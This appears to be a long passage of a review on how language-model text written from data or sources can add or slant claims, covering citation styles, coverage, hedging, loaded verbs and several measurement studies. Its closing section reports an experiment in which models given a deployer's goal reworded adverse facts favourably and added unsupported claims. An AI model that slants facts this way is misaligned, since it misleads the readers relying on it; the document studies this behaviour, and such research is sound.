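The rules also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, as one would expect of a system that covers only what its author foresaw. Their fluency fell from 4.81 to 4.39 and their score for adding no extra information from 5.47 to 5.00, while the Mixtral system improved on both.

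Language models that write the rules can narrow the gap in fluency, at least on familiar data. When Warczyński and colleagues had people check 75 outputs from each of three systems, the rules written by Llama had the fewest awkward passages. The programs that GPT-4.1 wrote for Lango and Dušek also had slightly fewer awkward outputs than Llama 3.3 writing freely. But when Llama 3.3 judged grammar, the result depended on the test data:

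| Test data | GPT-4.1's programs | Llama 3.3, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WebNLG | 73% grammatical | 75% grammatical |
| GEM, true facts | 73% | 98% |
| GEM, names swapped | 52% | 82% |

Llama evaluated its own output here, which may have helped it. Some of the programs also failed when dates in the GEM data were formatted differently.

### Five kinds of answer, from quotation to free writing

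Fluency matters less if the text does not answer the question. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how useful people found answers with different amounts of free wording, and how hard the answers were to check. They defined five kinds of answer by how a passage $u$ of the answer, usually a sentence, relates to the set $Q$ of source quotations it cites. Suppose someone asks whether the clinic met its target in 2025, and the report states that the wait "fell to 38 days" and that "the target is 30 days".

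| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | $u$ is a single quotation | The two passages of the report, listed |
| Quoted | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and $u$ contains every quotation in quotation marks | In 2025, the wait "fell to 38 days", and "the target is 30 days". |
| Paraphrased | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | Waits came down to 38 days in 2025, and the clinic is aiming for 30. |
| Entailed | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | No, the wait was 8 days above the target. |
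| Abstractive | $Q \Rightarrow$ the cited claims in $u$, which may contain others | No, because the clinic is short of doctors. |

The double arrow means the answer and its quotations convey the same information. The single arrow means the answer may omit information or draw a conclusion, but not add anything. Only the abstractive kind allows unsupported claims.

Worledge and colleagues built one system for each kind. GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers to each question, and software kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were quoted. GPT-4 then rewrote the chosen answer as a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive version without seeing the sources again. All five systems therefore started from the same evidence, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the wording.

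They added two systems that work differently. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex service looked for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini app as of August and September 2024, with its feature for double-checking responses.

The 480 questions came in four kinds: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and health questions from the public. Thirty-one crowd workers rated fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3 and were timed as they checked each sentence's citations.

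From one end of the range to the other, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The 200% figure is odd because, on a scale from 1 to 3, it would mean that every answer went from the lowest mark to the highest. Worledge and colleagues may have rescaled the ratings, so the direction of the change in usefulness is more informative than its size.

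The other two extremes both come from the system that answered from memory. Worledge and colleagues' counts of citation failures show how little support was lost before that point:

| System | Sentences with full support | Sentences with no citation | Cited, but without full support | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 7% | 3% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 3% | 8% | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 3% | 12% | 33 |
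| Abstractive | 76% | 10% | 14% | 38 |
| GPT-4 from memory, with Vertex | 43% | 38% | 18% | 34 |
| Gemini app | 17% | 70% | 13% | 48 |

Entailed answers were more than 40% shorter than quoted ones and considerably more useful, while the share of fully supported sentences fell by only five points. That share fell steeply when the model could add its own claims, especially when the system looked for sources after writing. This suggests that a system can get much of the benefit of free wording without letting the model choose the facts.

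Failures in the entailed answers were harder to spot, however. Most were sentences only partly supported by their citations, which a reader can discover only by opening the sources. In the quoted answers, most failures were sentences with no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. The entailed sentences also had more citations each, 1.9 on average compared with 1.2. But the entailed answers had little more than half as many sentences, so the time to check a whole answer rises less than the time to check each sentence.

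Quotations can fail too, though rarely. Reviewers found 3 faulty citations among 1,383 in the quoted answers, all with quotations taken out of context. One answer about property rights in India quoted a statement from a multiple-choice question in which the reader had to judge whether the statement was true or false.

Paraphrasing seems to offer the worst trade-off of the five for most questions. It made each sentence take over 40% longer to check and did not shorten the answer. It also made answers no more useful for health questions or questions that combined several passages. It helped mainly when the source was in the wrong style. For example, a quoted answer for a third-grader described a church with a "bicameral" convention and "synodical" governance, and the paraphrase replaced those terms with simpler words.

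The reasons for low ratings also varied with the question. Worledge and colleagues examined up to 40 quoted answers of each kind that had missed the top mark for usefulness:

- For health questions, 20 of 25 were too long. One answer about how often to test blood sugar went through the finger prick, the test strip and the meter, one quotation at a time.
- For questions that combined passages, 21 of 40 gave the facts without the conclusion.
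- For explanations to third-graders, 28 of 39 were in an unsuitable style.

Rewriting usually solved these problems. When a quoted answer did not get the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version did 89.6% of the time.

The raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether an answer was correct, so these ratings measure how useful it seemed. The Gemini app scored about as well as the entailed answers for usefulness and fluency, although only about one in six of its sentences had full support.

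As a measurement of products, the study is now mainly of historical interest, since several generations of models have followed GPT-4 and the 2024 Gemini app. Newer models may cite far better. The limits of quotation should last longer, because a better model can't make a source shorter, simpler or more explicit.

Worledge and colleagues recommend a different kind of answer for each use:

| Situation | Recommended answer | Examples |
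|---|---|---|
| High stakes, and the source is already in a suitable form | Extractive or quoted | Finding legal documents, reading patient histories |
| High stakes, but the source needs rewriting or reasoning | Paraphrased or entailed | Turning a consultation into medical notes, simplifying a contract |
| Low stakes | Abstractive | Slogans, party ideas, help with grammar |

They consider the second situation the hardest and would still have an expert check the result. The recommendations are reasonable inferences from the ratings, but the study did not test them with lawyers or doctors at work.

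### Three ways to lose an answer

A system can reduce its errors by saying less, so an error rate means little without a measure of coverage. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, measured both. They trained Qwen3-32B on different datasets, then had it describe subjects such as weather data and ice hockey games. Training on the E2E restaurant descriptions gave competitive error counts on some of the simpler data, but the texts covered substantially less of the input. The restaurant descriptions may have taught the model to omit things, since the E2E challenge's organisers sampled 50 of them and found that 11 left out part of their data.

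For a system that takes its facts from a store, whether a database or a set of documents, coverage depends on three conditions:

$$\text{coverage} = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{usable as it stands} \mid \text{found}).$$

If the store contains the facts for 80% of questions, the software finds them 90% of the time, and 75% of what it finds answers the question without further reasoning, the system covers only 54% of questions, even though each step succeeds at least 75% of the time.

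**The fact is not in the store.** This was the main reason most of DataGemma's questions got no response. Somebody has to collect the missing data, because better software cannot supply it. A question about cancelled appointments, for example, will go unanswered until the clinic starts recording them.

**The system does not find the fact.** Worledge and colleagues' five systems declined to answer 44 of 300 questions when they had to search the web for sources. In 32 of these cases, the search returned nothing that addressed the question. Poor searching is a likelier cause than a lack of answers on the web, since these were mostly ordinary questions. In the other 12, the model declined even though a retrieved source contained the answer. The same systems declined none of another 300 questions for which the researchers supplied suitable passages.

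A system can also find the right document but fail to extract the words it needs, as the extractors tested on research papers often did. One user asked who played Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*. The retrieved text named Elaine Stritch, but the quoted answer stated only that "she" had a recurring role. The abstractive version included the name because GPT-4 could use its memory.

A model's memory also has gaps. On the 300 questions with suitable passages, GPT-4 with Vertex gave no answer to 28 and the Gemini app gave none to 42. Many of these questions were about obscure people and films. A good store can therefore increase coverage, and coverage falls when the store is incomplete or hard to search.

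Some questions need an inference that no stored item contains. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave each director's nationality in a separate quotation but didn't say whether they matched, while the entailed answer began with "No". Counting refusals misses this loss because the system did produce text, all of it relevant.

The same problem arises if someone asks when the clinic will meet its target. The wait fell by 3 days in a year and has 8 more to fall, so at that rate it would take about two years and eight months. No field or sentence in the clinic's records contains this figure. A template's author could have written the calculation in advance, and a renderer that does arithmetic could carry it out, but a system that only quotes can't give the answer. Letting the model infer it restores coverage but brings back the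 risk of a wrong inference, such as assuming that the rate will continue.

The remedies for the three losses are more data, better search and some freedom to reason. A user often can't tell which remedy is needed, because the result looks the same in each case. Developers can find out by giving the system the right passage directly. If it then answers correctly, the problem is in the store or the search.

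### Refusing, marking or writing freely

When verified material runs out, a system can refuse to answer, show unverified text with a mark, or let the model write freely as if nothing had happened. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the unverified answer is right, $b$ the benefit of a right answer, and $h$ the harm if the reader believes a wrong one. If a refusal counts as zero, free writing is worth

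$$p\,b - (1-p)\,h,$$

which is better than refusing when $h/b < p/(1-p)$. For an answer that is right 90% of the time, this means that the harm has to be less than nine times the benefit. Ideas for a birthday party will usually pass this test, but a drug dose may not.

With a mark, the reader can check the answer at some cost $c$ and catches a share $k$ of the errors. The value becomes

$$p\,b - (1-p)(1-k)\,h - c.$$

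Marking therefore helps only if readers check what is marked and find the errors. If $k$ is zero, the mark adds a burden and prevents no errors. SymGen's links saved its test readers time but did not help them catch more errors. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may not look closely at citations when checking is slow.

The costs fall on different people:

| Choice | Cost to the reader | Cost to the provider |
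|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no answer and has to look elsewhere | Loses users, or pays to extend the store and improve the search |
| Show unverified text with a mark | Has to notice the mark, understand it and do the checking | Has to design marks that readers understand, and looks less reliable |
| Write freely | Bears the harm of errors that nothing points out | Little at first, but possible complaints or lawsuits later |

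Free writing can also harm people who never see the answer, such as a patient whose doctor relies on an unsupported sentence.

A provider that judges its system by user ratings has a reason to prefer free writing. Unsupported statements did not noticeably lower the Gemini app's usefulness ratings, while a refusal disappoints the user immediately.

A refusal at least shows the reader that something is missing. Systems that silently drop a miscopied quotation or a statement that failed a check may return a shorter answer that looks complete. Adding a note that the system removed something would make the gap visible with almost no downside.

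Worledge and colleagues suggest that a general assistant should match the kind of answer to the question, for example by using quotations for health advice and writing freely about party ideas. It could also mix the two in one answer, quoting the most important facts and writing the rest more freely, as journalists do, or let the user choose. Routing requires the system to judge the stakes before it answers, which may not be possible from the question alone. For example, someone asking for party snacks may not mention that a guest has a nut allergy.

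## How wording makes claims of its own

A system that refuses to answer when its store lacks the needed facts can still mislead in the answers it does give. Unless a person has approved every sentence, the model writes the words between the verified values, and those words can make claims that checking the values won't catch.

### A sentence with one verified number

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes:

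> Despite new funding, waits fell only slightly, to 38 days.

The 38 matches the field for 2025, so a checker such as Proof-Carrying Numbers would mark it as verified. The rest of the sentence adds a good deal:

| Words | What a reader takes from them | Does the record back it? |
|---|---|---|
| Despite | The money should have cut waits by more | No, it contains no forecast |
| new funding | The clinic received new money | No, no field mentions funding |
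| waits | Patients' waits in general came down | Only the average did |
| fell | The figure is lower than before | Yes, 38 is less than 41 |
| only | Somebody expected or needed a larger fall | No |
| slightly | The fall is small by some standard | No field sets a standard |
| to 38 days | The 2025 average | Yes |

Whether "slightly" is accurate depends on the comparison. Three days is 7% of the 2024 average, which sounds small. But the clinic was 11 days above its target in 2024, so the fall also closed 27% of that gap. "Only" makes a stronger claim, because it presents the fall as a disappointment. The UK Government Statistical Service's *Writing about statistics* (2019) lists it among the value judgements that official statisticians should avoid.

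Together, the words suggest that the clinic wasted the money, though none of them states this. "Thanks to new funding, waits fell to 38 days" uses the same verified number but suggests the money was well spent.

### Presupposition and implicature

"New funding" is a *presupposition*, something the sentence takes for granted. Linguists test for presuppositions by negating a sentence or turning it into a question. "Waits did not fall despite new funding" and "Did waits fall despite new funding?" both still assume there was new funding. A checker that looks only at the main statement, that waits fell, will miss this. A single word can have the same effect. "Waits fell again" assumes an earlier fall, and "the clinic has stopped cancelling appointments" assumes that it used to cancel them.

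Users can supply presuppositions too. If someone asks why the new funding didn't help, a model that only offers reasons has accepted that there was new funding and that it didn't help. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) indicates that models are prone to this. It graded questions about false claims by how strongly they presupposed the claim. With its reasoning switched off, the open model GPT-OSS 20B was accurate 72.7% of the time at the lowest of five levels and 15.5% at the highest.

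An *implicature* is something readers infer from a sentence that doesn't literally state it. "Some patients waited less than 30 days" suggests that others waited longer. Unlike a literal statement, an implicature can be withdrawn without contradiction, for example by adding "in fact, all of them did".

Saying too little can also imply a claim. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks how a friend's performance at a talent show went and is told, "Alex sang a song." The expected interpretation is that the performance was dull. Similarly, if a patient asks whether the clinic did well in 2025 and the assistant answers only that the clinic recorded its waiting times, the patient may conclude that it did not do well.

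### Why a logically sound sentence can mislead

The word "and" can suggest a cause that connectives such as "because" and "so" would state outright. Suppose the record also shows that the clinic hired a second doctor in December 2025. The sentence "The clinic hired a second doctor and the average wait fell to 38 days" is then true, but most readers will think the doctor came first and brought the wait down.

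Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, build a general argument on cases like this. Their target is a kind of fact-checker in which a language model translates a claim into logical formulas and a program tests whether the formulas follow from verified facts. They call a text misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported, and they count as implied whatever human readers would typically infer. In symbols, let $d$ be the verified facts, $s$ the sentence, and $I(s)$ the set of inferences that readers typically draw from it. A sentence misleads in this sense if

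$$d \text{ entails } s, \quad \text{but } d \text{ does not entail } i \text{ for some } i \in I(s).$$

A logical checker tests only what the text states, not what it suggests. The guarantee for templates has the same limit, because it requires only that the record entail the filled-in text. A person who reads a template may notice what else it suggests, but the guarantee doesn't require anyone to do so.

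Chan and colleagues start from a single verified fact, $A$: tariffs for France will go up 10%. Standard logic then permits all of these sentences:

| Logical step | Sentence it permits | What readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, so $A$ or $B$ | Tariffs will go up 10% for France or some other European countries | Tariffs for other countries may go up |
| $A$, so $A$ and $A$ | Tariffs for France will go up 10%, and tariffs for France will go up 10% | There will be two rises |
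| $A$, so if $B$ then $A$ | If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up 10% | If interest rates do fall, tariffs will not go up |
| $A$, so if not $A$ then $B$ | If tariffs for France do not go up, French goods will flood the market | If they do go up, there will be no flood |
| $A$, so possibly $A$ | Tariffs for France may go up 10% | They may not go up |

The verified fact supports none of the inferences in the last column.

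These examples are constructed, and Chan and colleagues do not measure how often such sentences occur. The two "if" examples also depend on a peculiarity of standard logic, in which "if $B$ then $A$" is true whenever $A$ is true, even if $B$ is unrelated to $A$. Both would probably fail under a better translation of the everyday word "if". The "or" and "possibly" examples are harder to dismiss because they follow even on an ordinary reading.

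"Possibly" matters most in practice because language models hedge often. "The clinic's average wait may have been 38 days" passes a logical check, but it suggests that the clinic doesn't know its own figure. Dropping a "may" that is in the source overstates the evidence, and adding one understates it. Reporting verbs also affect certainty. "The clinic claims that its average wait was 38 days" casts doubt on the figure, while "the clinic admits" makes it sound shameful.

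Chan and colleagues object that requiring a sentence to pass both the logical test and a second test for misleading inferences would reject conclusions that people rightly accept. For example, if the US central bank may raise interest rates, almost everyone agrees that it also may not, although this doesn't follow in standard logic. This is a serious problem for a fact-checker, which has to judge whatever claims people make. It is a smaller problem for a system that writes from a record, because the system can leave the sentence out.

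Chan and colleagues also doubt that showing users the logical steps would help, because many people would not read them, and those who did might not notice what the sentence wrongly suggests. One objection is that anyone who wants to deceive will prefer a plain falsehood. Chan and colleagues reply that language models could learn to write sentences that get past a logical filter.

Other researchers still treat entailment as a goal the field has yet to reach. In *SoK*, a review of 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) propose that the evidence should entail the explanation given for a verdict. They also point out that fact-checkers generally don't record whether a reworded claim would get the same verdict. If Chan and colleagues are right, the evidence can entail two wordings that still leave readers with different beliefs.

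### Verbs that carry a judgement

One word may express both a fact and a judgement, so it is often impossible to delete the judgements and keep the facts. *Floating Constraints in Lexical Choice* (Elhadad, Robin and McKeown, 1997) discusses this problem in several text generators, including ADVISOR-II, which advised students on courses. "The student enjoyed the AI class" conveys that the student took the class and found it interesting. In a basketball report, "crushed" conveys a win by a large margin, and "edged out" a win by a narrow one.

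A single judgement can also appear in very different parts of a sentence. Elhadad and colleagues give four ways to suggest that the AI class is difficult:

- with a quantity: AI has many assignments
- with an adjective: AI, which is difficult, has seven assignments
- with a verb: AI requires seven assignments
- with a connective: AI is interesting, but it has six assignments

In the last sentence, "it has six assignments" would be neutral on its own. "But" turns it into a drawback, because the reader knows that interesting classes attract students and difficult ones put them off. A filter that removed every adjective would not change the first or third sentence.

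ADVISOR-II took an evaluation of the class as input, along with the number of assignments. It could use "requires" only if the input included the judgement that the class was difficult. Otherwise, it had to use a neutral verb such as "has". The input therefore supported the word "requires" just as it supported the number "six". A language model given only the number of assignments may write "requires" even if nobody has judged the class.

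The boundary between content and wording is therefore partly a design decision. If the clinic's managers add a field that rates the 2025 result as disappointing, "only" conveys their rating, but without that field it conveys a judgement added by the model.

Verbs can imply a size as well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Verb Selection for Data-to-Text Generation*, collected 21,766 pairs of a verb and a percentage from *Wall Street Journal* articles of 1987 to 1989. These are four of the verbs for a decrease:

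| Verb | Median decrease | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | 5.5% | 2.0% to 8.7% |
| Fall | 8.9% | 4.2% to 24.0% |
| Tumble | 24.9% | 10.0% to 39.2% |
| Plunge | 34.1% | 15.1% to 58.0% |

The clinic's average wait went down by 7.3%, a typical drop for "eased" or "fell" but not for "tumbled" or "plunged". Someone who read only that waits had "plunged" from 41 days, and took the verb to mean the median drop it is used for, would expect a new average of about 27 days.

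These figures describe how financial journalists wrote in the 1980s, and the researchers warn that readers may interpret the verbs differently. The researchers wanted to make generated text less repetitive, but a program that picks verbs only for variety could exaggerate a 3% fall in profits by writing that they "plummeted".

Adjectives and vague quantities raise the same difficulty. *Compliant toddlers and minor train delays*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, describes complaints about the words "vast" and "overwhelming" in statements about the sex of domestic abuse victims. The regulator concluded that these words could give a misleading picture of the figures. It also warns against using "most" for a share just over half, since many readers will imagine a larger one. For the clinic, "most patients waited less than 38 days" would be unsupported as well as vague. A few very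 long or very short waits can shift an average, so the record doesn't show whether most patients waited more or less than 38 days.

### Order and omission

Even if every word is fair, the choice and order of facts can favour one side. Hovy (1988) demonstrates this in *Two Types of Planning in Language Generation* with PAULINE, a program that could produce more than 100 versions of one episode at Yale University in April 1986. Students had built a shantytown on a plaza to press Yale to sell its investments in companies doing business in South Africa. Officials tore it down, the police arrested 76 students, and Yale later let the students rebuild it.

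The program worked from a single set of about 120 data elements. Its user chose which side to favour and how formal to be. Two of the versions differ as follows:

| | Favouring the students | Favouring Yale |
|---|---|---|
| The students | "a large number of concerned students" | "a few shiftless students" |
| The end of the first shantytown | Officials "destroyed" it | Officials "removed" it |
| Facts only in this version | The 76 arrests, and support from local people and faculty | Yale's request to build elsewhere, and its plan to send a commission to South Africa |

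To describe the number of students, PAULINE gathered phrases such as "a few", "many" and "a number", each stored with its connotations, and picked one that suited the chosen opinion. It also had phrases for joining facts, such as "X; however, Y", where the speaker's feelings about X affect how Y comes across, even if Y is neutral.

The version favouring Yale also goes beyond selecting facts, describing the students as having "taken over" the plaza and Yale as having "given in". Hovy notes that neither notion was in the data. The program inferred both using rules that specified which interpretations would help its side.

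PAULINE's user had to choose the slant, but a language model can pick one up from its training text or from the wording of a question, so its output may be slanted even though nobody chose that.

The order of information can matter even without loaded words. "Waits fell to 38 days, but the clinic missed its target" ends on the failure, and reversing the clauses ends on the improvement. IESE Business School describes an online scorecard for choosing a hospital that listed measures of quality first, and people looked at those measures most. This doesn't prove that position was responsible, because they may have cared most about quality. There is stronger evidence in a second finding, that people made worse choices when the researchers sorted the hospitals by quality than when the hospitals were sorted by distance, although the information was accurate in both cases.

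Choosing a starting point is a form of omission. If the clinic's average wait had been 35 days in 2023, a report could truthfully say that waits had fallen since 2024 or that they had risen since 2023. The Government Statistical Service therefore tells statisticians not to start a series at a point that could look biased.

### Added claims, slant and style

These devices can lead to three outcomes, which call for different responses:

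| Outcome | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added claim | Readers come to believe something that the record doesn't back | "Despite new funding, waits fell to 38 days" |
| Supported but slanted claim | The record backs everything, but an equally accurate wording would leave a different impression | "The clinic is still 8 days above its target" or "The clinic has closed over a quarter of the gap to its target" |
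| Harmless style | Changing the words changes nothing that readers believe or decide | "The average fell to 38 days" or "The average went down to 38 days" |

An added claim is unsupported, so it is an error even if it turns out to be true. Slant is harder to call an error. Both sentences about the target are correct, and two honest editors might disagree about which to print. Printing both facts would usually be fairer, but any text has to leave something out. Treating differences of style as errors makes a system less fluent with no benefit.

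The boundaries are not sharp. "Slightly" is a slanted description if the record has no standard for it, but it becomes a claim that software can check once someone defines a slight change as one under 10%. An omission can also go beyond slant. Readers who see the 38 days without the note that the figure excludes patients who gave up waiting form a belief that the full record contradicts, although every word they read was accurate.

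Whether a word choice slants a claim also depends on the reader. An economist may treat "eased" and "fell" as interchangeable, while a patient may take "eased" to mean that the problem is nearly over.

### Judgements that readers want

Removing every inference and evaluation would be a mistake. The Government Statistical Service guidance that rules out "only" also tells statisticians to do much more than put numbers into words, and to explore causes as far as the evidence allows. The Government Analysis Function's *Writing about data* (2025), which updates that guidance, tells writers to help readers see whether a 2% rise is unusual compared with previous years, other countries or the policy target. Without such context, a patient who learns that the average wait is 38 days may not know whether to look for another clinic.

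Experiments support this advice. *Bringing meaning to numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments on how people use figures about the quality of health care. According to a 2008 conference summary of the same work, students, working-age adults and elderly people judged hospitals or health plans. Half saw only the numbers, and the other half also saw labels indicating how good or bad each number was. People who saw the labels made more use of the quality figures. The labels also reduced the influence of irrelevant moods on the judgements of people who were less comfortable with numbers.

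So a system that prints only numbers may be accurate and still leave many readers unable to use them. But the researchers supplied the labels in these experiments, much as ADVISOR-II received its evaluations as input. The results support giving readers judgements that someone has made on stated grounds, but don't show that a model's own "only slightly" would help. The labels also had more influence on people who were less comfortable with numbers, so an unfounded label would probably mislead those readers most.

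Often a writer can give the comparison and let the reader judge. "The average wait fell by 3 days, or 7%, and is 8 days above the target" is more informative than "only slightly", and the record supports all of it. The comparison still influences the reader, since someone chose the target over, say, the national average. But the reader can see which standard the sentence uses and disagree with it.

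## How often models add claims or slant through wording

The clinic's sentence about new funding is invented, so it doesn't show how often real models write such claims. Several groups have tried to measure this. Some marked every error in text written from data, some gave a model a reason to favour one side, and others looked for framing or presuppositions in news summaries and speeches. People agree fairly well on which numbers are wrong but much less on which words mislead, so the rates for slant are far less certain than those for plain errors.

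### Wrong words in text written from data

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people look for every mistake in 21 basketball stories, which averaged 289 words. Three neural systems had written seven stories each from game statistics. Three annotators who regularly watched or played basketball read all the stories, marked the errors and gave each one a type. The scheme has a separate category for wrong words:

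| Type of error | Example | Errors | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A half-time score of 59 instead of 46 | 184 | 67% |
| Name | The wrong arena or day of the week | 105 | 71% |
| Word | "Out-scored", for the team that was behind | 80 | 36% |
| Context | A player "added" points, which implies that he played for the other team | 19 | 37% |
| Not checkable | A player's average at one point in the season | 6 | 17% |
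| Other, or no majority for any type | | 24 | 4% |

Wrong words and misleading contexts made up 99 of the 418 errors, or almost five per story. Those errors could have remained even if software had supplied every number and name correctly. Thomson and Reiter estimate that a sports story needs fewer than one error to be publishable.

The count of 418 covers only false statements, so it omits claims that were true but unsupported by the data. In one example, the system named a team's next opponent although it had no data about future games. A correct guess would not have counted as an error. The number of unsupported claims was therefore probably higher.

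The three systems date from 2017 to 2020. Song and colleagues provide newer figures from texts describing weather data, ice hockey games and three other subjects. They had GPT-5.1 compare 100 texts per subject from each system they tested with the data and mark three main kinds of error. An *incorrect* span contradicts the data. A *not checkable* span is neither confirmed nor contradicted by the data. A *misleading* span may be literally true but is likely to give readers a wrong impression.

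The instructions to GPT-5.1 illustrate the difference with a text that says someone "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The data contain only her occupation and date of birth. "Popular" and "Indian" are not checkable, while "used to be" misleadingly suggests that she has died. These are the average numbers of errors per text:

| System | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
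| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on WebNLG | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

GPT-4.1 rarely contradicted the data, but it added uncheckable material about as often as the smallest model did. Such additions made up 69% of its errors, whereas 69% of the errors in the basketball stories were wrong numbers and names. The two studies used different data and defined errors differently, but the contrast suggests that as models improve, additions make up a larger share of their errors. DataGemma's answers from tables similarly had far more faults in the inferences than in the copied numbers.

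Training Qwen3-32B on WebNLG's plain descriptions cut the model's uncheckable additions by more than three quarters. Many of these additions may therefore be stylistic habits that training can change.

The figures for misleading spans deserve much less trust. Three of the researchers annotated 240 texts by hand, and Song and colleagues measured their agreement on each system's average number of errors. Agreement was 0.81 for incorrect facts, 0.50 for uncheckable ones and −0.07 for misleading ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Language models also disagreed, with GPT-5.1 marking 7 misleading spans and Gemini 2.5 Pro marking 57 in the same 48 weather texts. GPT-4.1's rate of 0.07 may therefore depend as much on the judge as on GPT-4.1. It also excludes slant through omission, because the judge was told not to count omissions as errors.

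### Data that the model has reason to doubt

A model might also depart from its data because the data conflict with what it learned in training. Lango and Dušek's results with swapped names suggested this. In September 2026, Dušek and three colleagues published a larger test, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026).

The study used 1,023 sets of true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Of these, 912 also had a false version, which swapped in other real names, dates and places, and a fictional version, which used invented ones. Nine open models described every set in four languages. Each model also classified every set as true, false or fictional. Another model, Kimi K3, then scored each description from 1 to 5 for how faithful it was to its data.

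False data lowered the average score by only 0.049 points, and fictional data by 0.030. The drop for false data may come entirely from bias in the judge, Kimi, which scored true data 0.35 points higher than human annotators did but false data only 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is almost four times the drop.

The results depended on which model judged the texts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty for false data was 0.177, more than three times as high as with Kimi. On 108 texts not used for tuning, DeepSeek's scores matched the human annotator's 48% of the time, compared with 71% for Kimi's. Kimi flagged unsupported information in less than 1% of the two largest models' texts, while DeepSeek flagged it in 3.2% to 10.7%, depending on how those models had classified the data.

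A model can't identify a false date if it never learned the true one, which weakens the test. The best model classified only 54% of the sets correctly, when guessing would get about 33%. However, Kochelka and colleagues also grouped the texts by the models' own classifications. The two largest models averaged 4.94 on data they classified as true and 4.92 on data they classified as false, so the classification seems to make little difference for them. The smallest models had a larger gap, 3.88 against 3.44, but their classifications were close to guesses.

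Models still failed in individual cases, such as when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. A renderer would have printed 2013, which is false but matches the data. Telling the models to treat all the data as authoritative barely changed the scores.

### The same facts with a goal attached

A company that deploys a model often wants something from the people who read its output. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (June 2026) tested whether stating such a goal changes how a model presents fixed facts. They wrote 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields, such as finance, health care and law. Each scenario describes a decision someone has to make and gives six relevant facts, three favourable and three adverse. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them.

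Each model summarised the facts twice, and only the opening instruction changed. The neutral instruction was to write a summary using only the provided facts. The other gave the model a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist working for a programme that aims to get more families to join a health plan. It contained no request to hide or soften anything.

To measure framing, Giannouris and colleagues had Qwen3-8B compare each sentence with the fact it conveyed. Let $P_y$ be the set of all pairs of a sentence $s$ and a fact $f$ that it expresses in the summary $y$, and let $g$ be the goal. The score $\phi(s,f,g)$ is 1 if the wording favours the goal more than a neutral statement of the fact would, −1 if it favours the goal less, and 0 otherwise. The framing score of a summary is the average,

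$$\psi(y) = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{(s,f)\in P_y}\phi(s,f,g),$$

and the effect of the goal is the difference between the two summaries,

$$D = \psi(y_{\text{goal}}) - \psi(y_{\text{neutral}}).$$

A $D$ of 0.2 could mean that one pair in five moved from neutral to favourable wording, or that one in ten moved from unfavourable to favourable.

In the health-plan scenario, one adverse fact is that a family may have to pay up to $8,900 a year. The summary written with the goal calls this "just $8,900". It also describes the lack of cover outside the plan's network, except in listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". Both phrases keep the fact but make it sound favorable. The summary then adds that this restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. The framing score measures only how the model words the supplied facts, so it isn't designed to catch that addition.

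The researchers tested 12 configurations of models. These six show the range:

| Model | Shift in framing | Shift in order | Shift in inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.146 | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.196 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.234 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | 0.305 | 0.171 | 0.002 |

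Framing moved towards the goal in all 12 configurations, by 0.20 on average. The change in how often a favourable fact came before an adverse one (second column) averaged 0.11, or about 11 percentage points. The framing shift was larger with reasoning switched on in all four models tested both ways, though only DeepSeek V4's increase was substantial.

The share of adverse facts included in summaries barely changed, from 99.6% under the neutral instruction to 98.5% with a goal. A check for missing facts would therefore have found little wrong, although the share of summaries that left out at least one fact rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

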